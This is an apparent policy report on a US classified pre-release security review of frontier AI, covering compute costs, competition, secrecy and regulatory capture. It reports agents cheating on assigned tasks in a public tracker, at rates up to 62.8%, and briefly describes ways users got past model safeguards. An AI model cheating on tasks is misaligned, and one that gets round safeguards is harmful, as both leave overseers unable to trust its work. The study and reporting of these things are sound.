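A frontier developer's largest expense is computing power, or compute. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is more than the $8.945 billion it spent in the first half of the year, a figure EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) took from the company's filing for a stock market listing. Clearances and secure rooms look cheap by comparison, but not every developer has Anthropic's budget, and a security gate also imposes burdens that aren't financial.

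### How concentrated frontier AI was before the review

The research group Epoch AI estimated how much compute the five largest developers used at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the estimate as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same capacity.

| Developer | Estimated H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
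| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

If these five were the whole market, its HHI would be about 2,200, and US agencies would consider it highly concentrated. The estimates date from five months before Executive Order 14409, so the classified review cannot have caused this concentration.

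However, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers together used less than half of global AI compute. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and systems that choose ads and social media posts. A challenger could therefore still find chips to rent, but rental prices had risen by about 30 percent by May. OpenAI and Anthropic were also adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. In a deliberately simple projection, Epoch AI calculates that if the two started with 20 percent of the world's compute and grew a third faster than the total each year, they would have about 80 percent within five years.

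OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for one data center and part of another. A developer that wants its own data center has to spend about $38 billion up front on a typical one-gigawatt site, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The largest cloud companies' capital spending on AI should reach nearly $700 billion this year, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

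Revenue is concentrated too. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI took in $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. In August, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put their annualized revenues at $65 billion and just over $40 billion, in a generative AI market approaching $200 billion. In a $200 billion market, those two companies alone would contribute

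32.5² + 20² ≈ 1,460 points

to the HHI, whatever shares the others had. Annualized revenue is an unreliable measure, though. In October, OpenAI reported about $50 billion, which was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

The HHI also does not show whether the same company stays in the lead. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, well below OpenAI's, but it overtook OpenAI's within months.

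### How closely other developers follow

Open-weight developers come close to the frontier with far less money. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score on an index of AI tests to when the weights of a model with the same score were released.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights released | Lag at release |
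|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days |

The lag grows by a day every day until the developer releases a better model. By December 3 it was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Ergo. Raschka gives no figure for Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral released in late October. The index covers only models on public sale, so the lag behind the leading labs' internal models is probably longer.

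The gap is wider in hacking, which the government's classified benchmark tests. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores about as well as closed models did 6 to 7 months earlier.

Customers are using open models for serious work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. They also report that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day. That is twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March, although OpenAI's volume has probably grown since then. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open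 model cost 60 percent as much as the leading closed one in September and scored only three points lower on another index. The leading companies seem to face some competition on price. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

But these developers have much less revenue, despite being close in quality. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI.

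This evidence of entry is also less reassuring about small American developers than it first appears. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of important open-weight releases. All four releases listed for 2026, through August, come from Moonshot and Z.ai, Chinese companies that do not depend on American clearances. The leading American open-weight model now comes from Amazon, which can afford any security gate.

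### Why training is cheaper than the spending suggests

A single successful model can cost much less than a developer's total budget suggests. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has contributed more than anything else to the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

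Better methods help companies catch up by letting them match last year's abilities with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed falls severalfold each year, but the estimates it compares range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, so nobody knows the rate precisely.

However, the final training run is only a small part of the development cost. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company trying to discover new methods has to pay for many failed experiments, some of which its followers can skip. For a company at the frontier, the cost of a gate is therefore better compared with the development budget than with the cost of the final run.

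### An illustrative gate costing $40 million a year

Nobody has published what the US review costs developers. Suppose that a gate costs every developer $40 million a year for vetted staff, secure computers and inspections. This is deliberately high compared with the roughly $124,000 a year that a small defense contractor might pay. For a developer with an $8 billion budget, the cost is

$40 million ÷ $8 billion = 0.5 percent

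and for one with $150 million, it is

$40 million ÷ $150 million ≈ 27 percent.

Judging by real budgets, the large developer's budget in this example is, if anything, too low. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, and its operating expenses reached $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The small developer's budget is probably also too low. The Chinese developer MiniMax spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $312 million in the first six. At those rates, the same gate would cost about 10 percent of MiniMax's annual spending and 6 percent of Z.ai's, which a company with patient investors could survive.

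Now suppose that five developers have market shares of 35, 25, 20, 12 and 8 percent, and that the last of them is the one with $150 million. The HHI is

35² + 25² + 20² + 12² + 8² = 2,458

If the gate drives the smallest developer out and the other four divide its customers in proportion to their size, their shares rise to about 38, 27, 22 and 13 percent, and the HHI rises to about 2,828. The HHI would rise to 3,018 if all the customers went to the largest developer, and to 2,650 if they all went to the developer that had 12 percent of the market.

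A gate can do about as much harm by keeping a company out. Suppose a sixth developer would have entered and taken 10 percent of the market, drawing customers from the other five in proportion to their size. The HHI would have fallen to about 2,091. If the gate deters that company, the index stays at 2,458 and the market shares show no change.

### Which assumption decides the result

The example's result depends mostly on who has to pass the gate, and much less on the $40 million.

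| Version of the gate | Cost to the $8 billion developer | Cost to the $150 million developer | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to everyone | 0.5% | 27% | About 2,828 if the small developer leaves |
| Applies only above a capability threshold that the small developer has not reached | 0.5% | None | 2,458 or lower |
| Applies to everyone, but the government pays | None | None | 2,458, unless the small developer waits longer |
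| Applies to everyone and excludes foreign staff | 6.8% | 43% | About 2,828 if the small developer leaves |

A threshold can make the gate an advantage for the small developer, much as the current exemption for open-weight models does. If the small developer gained two percentage points of share from the largest developer while the latter waited for its review, the HHI would fall from 2,458 to 2,358.

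The benefit lasts only while the small developer stays below the threshold. If officials fix the threshold at a certain level of ability, cheaper training will gradually bring smaller companies over it. Suppose the budget needed to reach that level falls by two-thirds each year, from $150 million to $50 million and then to about $17 million. The cost of a $40 million gate would rise from 27 percent of the budget to 80 percent, and then to 240 percent. A threshold that rises with the frontier avoids this, but it would also exempt models as dangerous as those officials used to review.

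If the government pays for a security gate, developers avoid the expense but may still face a delay. If officials hold each new model for 30 days, every developer waits equally, and one that releases a model every 90 days loses a third of its cycle. But if developers must also have cleared staff, a small newcomer without them could wait 243 days, or 2.7 of those cycles, and could leave the market even though the gate was free.

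Excluding foreign staff is the one version that costs the large developer a noticeable amount, because the expense grows with the number of employees. Suppose that it has 2,000 technical staff, the small developer has 100, and half of each group are foreign nationals. If replacing each of them costs an extra $500,000 a year, the totals are

$40 million + 1,000 × $0.5 million = $540 million

for the large developer and

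$40 million + 50 × $0.5 million = $65 million

for the small one. The small developer still bears the heavier burden relative to its budget, even if it can replace everyone it loses.

The threshold therefore matters most, because a developer below it avoids the expense, the delay and the staffing rule. For developers above it, equal waiting times for clearances matter more than who pays for them, unless the rule also excludes foreign staff.

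### Why delay can cost more than the gate

Any company that can train and sell a frontier model has probably already raised enough money to pay for a gate. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was more than $10.9 billion, according to Landymore, and $40 million is less than half a percent of that. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute growth.

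Time is much more expensive for such a company. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out at about $185 million a day, so it earns $40 million in a little over five hours. Suppose that a new model would raise its revenue by 10 percent. A 30-day hold would then cost it

30 × $18.5 million ≈ $555 million

in sales, or about 14 times the gate's annual cost, for a single release. This is an upper estimate under that assumption, because some customers would only postpone their spending. If the developer's own safety tests take 21 days and can run during the government's review, the hold adds only nine days.

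A hold also shortens a developer's lead. Claude Fable 5.1 had been on sale for 64 days when Moonshot released the weights of a model that matched it, so a 30-day hold would have cut that lead nearly in half.

An uncertain hold is worse than a predictable one of the same average length, especially for a small company. A start-up with enough cash to last 45 days past its planned release date can survive a hold that always lasts 30 days. If the hold is equally likely to last zero or 60 days, the average is the same, but the start-up has an even chance of running out of money. Investors who understand this may refuse to fund it or demand a larger share of the company.

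Uncertainty also makes compute more expensive, because a developer that doesn't know its release date doesn't know when it will need chips to serve new customers. It can reserve them early and risk paying for idle capacity, or rent them at short notice. Anthropic told investors that compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year deals, and it attributed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to this. Anthropic could absorb the loss because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. A start-up that made the same mistake on a smaller scale might fail before releasing its next model.

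## Who may test the models, and whether companies compete on safety

Security-clearance requirements could weaken competition on safety even if every developer could afford them and survive the wait for clearance. Developers compete to be safer than their rivals, and to look safer, and this competition depends on who may test the models and who sees the results.

### How secrecy could weaken safety competition

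Customers can choose a safer model only if they know which one it is. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million to make its model less likely to leak customers' data. If published tests reveal the improvement, and cautious customers bring in an extra $15 million in profit, the work pays for itself. If the results are classified, those customers have no reason to switch, and the developer needs some other reason to spend the money, such as fear of a lawsuit. Knowing that a model has been through the government's review would not help customers much, because all the leading closed models would have been through it.

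Developers might then compete for officials' trust instead. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, predicts in SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) that clearances and geopolitical alignment will become "as critical to a frontier lab's valuation as its raw compute".

Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to learn from one another's failures. According to SecureWorld, earlier tests by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, showed that users could get around Anthropic's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed something, or by substituting characters in a request. Anthropic fixed both weaknesses, and because they became public, other developers could test their own models for them. If officials find a similar weakness in a classified test, only the model's developer may hear about it,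 and its rivals could release models with the same flaw.

Officials could warn the other companies privately, but that is difficult. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, Khan (2026) notes that using classified intelligence in model testing requires clearances and data-sharing arrangements that don't yet exist in usable form. She thinks getting the information to the right people may be a much bigger problem than gathering it.

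Restricting who may test models before release hurts outside researchers most. They can examine a model once it is on general sale, but by then any dangerous ability is available to everyone, and they see only the version with safeguards. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, expects that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate early access. Yet outsiders find problems that developers miss. Amazon researchers, not government testers, found the way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards that led to the June export order.

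The secrecy that comes with clearance requirements makes it even harder for outsiders to judge developers' safety claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), whose contributors include researchers at Oxford, Stanford and the testing organization METR, found that outsiders already lacked reliable ways to do so five months before the executive order.

### How secrecy could strengthen it

Developers are more candid with a tester who will keep their secrets. They have sometimes given versions of their models with reduced safeguards to CAISI, so that its staff could look for national security risks. A company would be reckless to give such a version to anyone who might leak it.

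Some subjects also require secrecy. To judge whether a model could help build a biological weapon, testers need to know which steps are difficult, and an attacker could learn the same thing from a published test. No private tester can match the government's classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computers.

Government testers can also hold every developer to one standard, while companies that test themselves can choose methods that make their models look safer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* illustrates this with an invented company, Unicorn AI. The company's own tests place its new model just below a danger threshold for hacking. Federal testers then use tools that the company doesn't have and find that the model is over the threshold. The regulator later makes the better testing method a minimum standard for all developers, so Unicorn's rivals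 benefit from its mistake even though the dispute never becomes public.

This arrangement would improve the least careful companies but give the most careful ones little reason to exceed the minimum. To reward them, the government would have to publish results by company name. This would keep most of the benefits of secrecy, which come from protecting the test questions and the unreleased model, not the results. But developers would be less candid, and while testing is voluntary, one that expects an embarrassing public result can decline to take part. A legal duty to submit models would remove that choice.

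Khan suggests a compromise for the reports that companies write about their own models. OpenAI's proposal would let each company decide what to redact. Khan would require every report to cover the same topics in the same detail. Companies would also file an unredacted copy with a regulator, who could check whether the redactions were justified.

### What wartime secrecy did to American inventors

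During the Second World War, the United States Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order stopped examination of the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or applying for a patent abroad. Officials lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended.

The economist Daniel Gross (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used patent records to study how the orders affected companies and technologies. The orders kept sensitive technology out of public view, but companies that received them moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and this shift lasted until at least 1960. The orders also restricted commercial use of the inventions and hampered later inventions that built on them.

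The effect on later inventions is the most relevant to AI safety, because researchers cannot build on findings they have never seen. It should be strongest for weaknesses that appear only in classified test results. Executive Order 14409 classifies the government's benchmark but leaves companies free to publish their own safety research. A developer can also use what it learns about its own model, whereas a wartime inventor could not freely sell a secret invention. For both reasons, the harm to research is probably smaller than it was for patents.

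Two other differences make secrecy more harmful in AI. The classified benchmark has no natural end date, as the wartime orders did. AI also develops much faster than radar did, so a weakness kept secret for a year could reappear in several generations of other companies' models.

### Three government testing programs

The United States has two programs for testing frontier models, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests products from many of the same companies. They differ most in how much the public learns.

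| | Classified US benchmark | US Commerce Department center (CAISI) | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | National Security Agency | Civilian agency | Civilian agency |
| Subject | Cyber capability | Capabilities and security risks | Capabilities, security and safety research |
| Amount of testing | No public count | More than 40 assessments by May 2026 | Three years of testing |
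| Published results | None required | Public reports until June 2026 | Detailed findings on named models |

The public knows almost nothing about the results of the classified benchmark. The administration has also declined to produce key documents about the framework of rules around it, despite an agreement it made with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. De Mooy proposes keeping technical findings classified but publishing yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided. These figures would help Congress judge the process, but they would help a hospital choose between two models only if they named the models.

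CAISI has done a lot of testing, but it no longer publishes what it learns, following the June instruction to stop. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November it still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), another version of the story, adds that the center's officials had recently been reporting informally to the White House, at the White House's request. Companies that compete on safety gain little from having a civilian tester if it reports privately to the White House.

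Britain's institute shows that a government can publish much more about cyber capability, the subject kept secret in the American benchmark. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it reported on December 1 that these two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute gave the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run, $168, and explained that the test was easier than a real attack because it had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Readers can therefore judge how much the result proves.

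The AI Security Institute has no power to block a model and does not want any. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes the institute's role as contributing expertise to technical standards, not imposing requirements. The institute therefore depends on developers' willingness to give it access. Another open question, according to Conner, is whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the most informative of the three programs could lose early access to American models.

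Publishing hacking scores would not necessarily make companies compete on safety, because a high score shows that a model is powerful, and some customers will take that as a recommendation. For companies to compete on safety, the public also needs to know how well the safeguards work and how the model behaves when nobody is checking.

### What public comparison reveals

In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of this second kind. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat on assigned tasks. The results below cover 25 scenarios.

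| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Of the five models, the worst cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. One of Google's two models cheated nearly eight times as often as the other, so a customer who relied on the company's reputation could make a bad choice. A review that only certified all five as safe enough for release would not show these differences.

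Gray Swan chose the tracker's scenarios, and a low rate of cheating in them does not prove that a model is honest elsewhere. Developers could also train their models to do well on these tests. It is too early to know whether any developer will change its training because of the results.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies instead of models. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in its rankings, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Anthropic came first overall, but OpenAI led in risk assessment, partly because it worked with a wider range of outside testers. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all received failing grades.

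Those movements are consistent with competition on safety, but they don't prove that companies improved in order to climb the rankings. The index also gives credit for transparency and governance, which may explain why Anthropic leads it while OpenAI has the lowest cheating rate. Customers need both kinds of comparison, and they can read both without a security clearance.

### Who could become an examiner

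Lawmakers, companies and advocacy groups disagree about who should test models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned November paper, proposes placing federal examiners inside the leading developers. A draft bill by Anthropic, at the other extreme, would not require evaluators to have a license.

| Proposal | Who could examine models |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Independent organizations with a license from a Commerce Department official |
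| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators without a license |
| Federation of American Scientists | Research centers that the Pentagon designates |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal examiners inside companies |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Resident federal examiners, plus specialists from a national laboratory |

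The FRONTIER Act would create a civilian regulator in the Commerce Department. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, explains that an under secretary would license assessment organizations, and each "very large" developer would have to retain one for continuous assessment. Assessors would see unredacted material. Because developers would hire their own assessors, an assessor might go easy on a client to keep the contract. The license is meant to prevent that, but it could itself become a barrier to entry if only a few organizations obtained one.

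Smaller developers would face lighter duties. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the July bill, reports that a "large" developer, which needs an annual audit, has at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. The illustrative developer with a budget of $150 million a year would spend

3 × $150 million = $450 million

in that time, so it would not need an audit. It would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents only if it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than that, so an efficient newcomer might approach the frontier without any duties under the bill.

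The SAFE AI Act would have the government test the models itself. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider it the strongest of three serious bills before Congress and the only bipartisan one. They note that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The third bill, the MONITOR Act, relies on independent organizations like FRONTIER does, but would require government approval before a release.

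Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, has the lowest barrier for examiners. The Next Web describes it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). A university group or a small testing company could qualify without applying to anyone, but developers could choose any evaluator, including an undemanding one. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power seems narrower than the one in the plan Anthropic published in June, which would let the government block or reverse the release of models that failed their tests. Khan compares the June plan to aviation regulation for that reason.

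Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would keep the classified benchmark but add a second assessment. The Pentagon would assign this to federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and parts of MITRE. These centers already have secure facilities, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The standards agency NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does.

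This would correct the NSA's mistakes faster than building a new profession of auditors. But it would admit only a handful of institutions, all of which already work for the government. A developer in a dispute with the Pentagon, as Anthropic is, might also doubt that an assessor the Pentagon chose was neutral.

The November paper proposes combining secret access with public standards. Within six months, NIST, the national laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels and the safeguards required at each level. Federal examiners would have full access to companies' facilities and models. The paper compares these examiners to the Pentagon staff who work inside contractors' factories. It does not explain how the government would choose or vet them, but they would be public employees, so a university researcher could qualify only by joining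 the government. The paper also says that outside researchers typically arrive only after something has gone wrong. This exaggerates the need for federal examiners, since CAISI had already tested unreleased models.

Resident examiners would be expensive. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's scenario, Unicorn AI is the twelfth company in the program and has a team of 10 to 12 examiners. At that size, the government would need 120 to 144 examiners for all twelve companies, plus laboratory specialists. By comparison, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency has 479 people to oversee more than 12,500 cleared facilities. Khan argues, however, that with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry built from scratch.

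Developers could also bring in outside assessors without waiting for Congress. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that they start hosting assessors now, to examine at least how they monitor and restrict their internal AI agents and whether their models are aligned. Developers would publish how they planned to respond to the findings. Assessors could work under the company's own security controls, so they would not necessarily need government clearances. However, a company could still refuse to host its harshest critics.

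The White House may partly decide who tests the models before Congress does. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. With less than a month left, developers will probably turn to testers they already know.

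## Whether security-gated oversight gets captured

Testers who already know the developers may do competent work, but they may also come to share the developers' view of what is safe enough. Officials who run a government review face the same risk, which economists and political scientists have studied in other industries for decades.

### How industries gain control of regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and benefit most from it. An industry can ask the government for subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, or fixed prices. Limits on new competitors are often worth more than a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. In return, the industry offers politicians votes and resources, such as campaign contributions.

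One of Stigler's examples was the United States' quotas on oil imports, which supposedly served national security by protecting the domestic supply in case of war. Stigler replied that a tariff would have done this more cheaply, with the profits going to the Treasury instead of the refiners. He estimated that the quotas cost Americans $5 billion or more a year.

An industry can also gain influence because officials depend on it for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes AI as especially prone to this, because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who recognize how little they know ask the dominant companies, which have a stake in the answer. Without lying, a developer could influence a review by choosing which risks to explain well.

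The "revolving door" is the movement of people between government and industry. An official who hopes to work for a company may treat it leniently, and a company that hires a former official gains contacts and inside knowledge.

### What would prove capture

People allege capture much more often than they prove it. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) cites an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the industry's new regulator, because he expected it to side with the railroads as it aged. The letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome predicted, though scholars have often quoted it as evidence of capture.

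Carpenter and Moss require three things of anyone who alleges capture:

1. an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's
3. intent and action by the industry that plausibly caused a good part of the shift

They accept that this standard will miss some real cases. They also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system. The public still gains from weakly captured regulation, which is a reason to repair a weakly captured review rather than abolish it.

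Harm to small firms does not by itself meet this standard. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes economist Sam Peltzman's point that a useful safety rule can still favor large companies. Drug approval, for example, costs more than many small innovators can easily afford.

The reimbursement of merger costs in the 1990s comes closer to meeting the standard. According to *The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2012), defense executives pressed for it, and John Deutch, who approved it, had sat on the advisory board of one of their companies, Martin Marietta. The industry's action and the policy shift are well documented, but the loss to the public is still in dispute.

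In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring the public interest by the laws Congress has passed. This is difficult with the AI review because Executive Order 14409 does not rest on a specific statute. The order's own aims are the best substitute. It provides for early access to help secure critical infrastructure, so officials would depart from its purpose if they gave early access to well-connected companies that run no such infrastructure while hospitals waited.

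### What secrecy adds

Secrecy removes some of the usual opposition to a bargain between officials and industry. Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. Small AI developers cannot bargain for similar treatment if they don't know what officials and the largest companies are discussing. This applies more to the selectively shared framework than to a test that officials hide from every developer, since developers have little to lobby about when none of them knows what the test contains.

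Security restrictions also limit what courts and legislators learn. A judge usually reviews a decision by examining the reasons and records behind it, and a legislator needs to know that a problem exists before asking about it. Without those records, it is hard to establish whether capture has occurred, even for honest officials trying to show that it hasn't.

Clearances may also strengthen the revolving door. A departing official who wants to keep a clearance active has a reason to join a company that already does classified work. GAO's *DOD Revolving Door* (1989) found that about 6,600 former military officers and civilian employees with industrial security clearances worked for defense contractors in fiscal years 1986 and 1987. That figure doesn't measure how many of them took those jobs because of the clearance.

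### The revolving door in defense

GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) matched Pentagon personnel records with tax data for 14 large contractors. In 2019, the contractors employed 1,718 former senior or acquisition officials who had left the Pentagon since 2014. They were 1.7 percent of all such officials who left in those years and about 0.11 percent of the contractors' workforces. Only 102 had been senior officials, such as generals, and the rest had worked in acquisition, for instance as program managers or contracting officers.

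The number of former officials per billion dollars of Pentagon contracts varies widely.

| Contractor | Former officials, 2019 | Pentagon contracts, fiscal 2019 | Officials per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Dynamics | 287 | $4.4 billion | 65 |
| Northrop Grumman | 289 | $4.8 billion | 60 |
| Raytheon Technologies | 315 | $7.5 billion | 42 |
| Boeing | 160 | $6.5 billion | 25 |
| Lockheed Martin | 253 | $13.4 billion | 19 |
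| McKesson (medical supplies) | 10 or fewer | $2.7 billion | Less than 4 |

Weapons makers hire far more former officials than companies that sell ordinary goods. They may want influence over a customer with unusual needs, or just need people who understand weapons. Among the weapons makers in the table, Lockheed Martin had by far the most contract money but the fewest former officials for its size, so hiring more officials does not necessarily lead to more sales.

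GAO's figures do not show what these people did in their new jobs. Officials knew of only a handful of reported violations by former Pentagon staff in a decade, but the Pentagon's inspector general does not keep a count. In one case, an official sought a job at Amazon while working on the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract. The inspector general found that the official had made false statements about the job search, and referred the case to the Justice Department, which declined to prosecute.

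Luechinger and Moser measured how much investors value these connections by studying people who moved between companies and Senate-confirmed Pentagon posts under six administrations. For each company, they predicted the stock's return on the day of the announcement from its past relationship with the overall market, then subtracted the prediction from the actual return to get the "abnormal" return. For example, if a stock was predicted to rise 0.3 percent and rose 1.12 percent, its abnormal return is 0.82 percent.

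That was the average when the president nominated someone connected to the company, based on 85 announcements. For a company worth $50 billion, it would be a gain of

0.0082 × $50 billion = $410 million

The gain was larger, 1.20 percent, when the announcement was more surprising. Made-up announcement dates produced no effect. When a company hired a former official, its stock rose 0.79 percent that day, but this result is statistically weaker and depends partly on a few extreme cases.

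The result for nominations is hard to explain by skill, because the company is usually losing the person to the government. Luechinger and Moser consider conflicts of interest the most likely reason, but stress that they have not proved wrongdoing by anyone. Investors might also be wrong, or might take the nomination as a sign that the Pentagon will want more of what the company sells. A later study of cabinet nominations under Presidents Trump and Biden, *Prediction Markets, the True Value of the Revolving Door and the US Cabinet* (Koch, Luechinger and Moser, 2024), again found large stock gains. But earlier research that Luechinger and Moser cite found no significant stock reaction to important news about Vice President Dick Cheney among companies connected to him.

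This evidence makes favoritism in defense agencies plausible, but it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. GAO counted people, and Luechinger and Moser measured expectations. Neither traced a decision from a company's request to a loss for the public. They also did not compare classified and unclassified work, so they cannot show that secrecy makes favoritism worse.

### Early evidence from AI policy

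In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), interviewed experts from government, research and civil society about industry influence. Most did not think that companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many were worried about how much influence the industry had. In 17 interviews, experts most often mentioned these channels:

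| Channel of influence | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Setting the policy agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' deference to the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that shut out newcomers. That concern was reasonable in early 2024, more than two years before the classified review. A secret review could have both problems if the reviewers were lenient toward companies they knew and the process was hard for other companies to enter.

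Wei and colleagues cite a finding that the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 percent in 2023, and that industry had hired 85 percent of them. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, more recently helped found a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies.

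Birhane and colleagues also searched 100 news articles for signs of capture and found 249, including lobbying and disputed interpretations of the law. "National interest" was among the arguments that most often accompanied these signs. The researchers say they did not measure how far capture occurs. News articles are also a poor source for private dealings over secret rules, so the method would miss much of what matters here.

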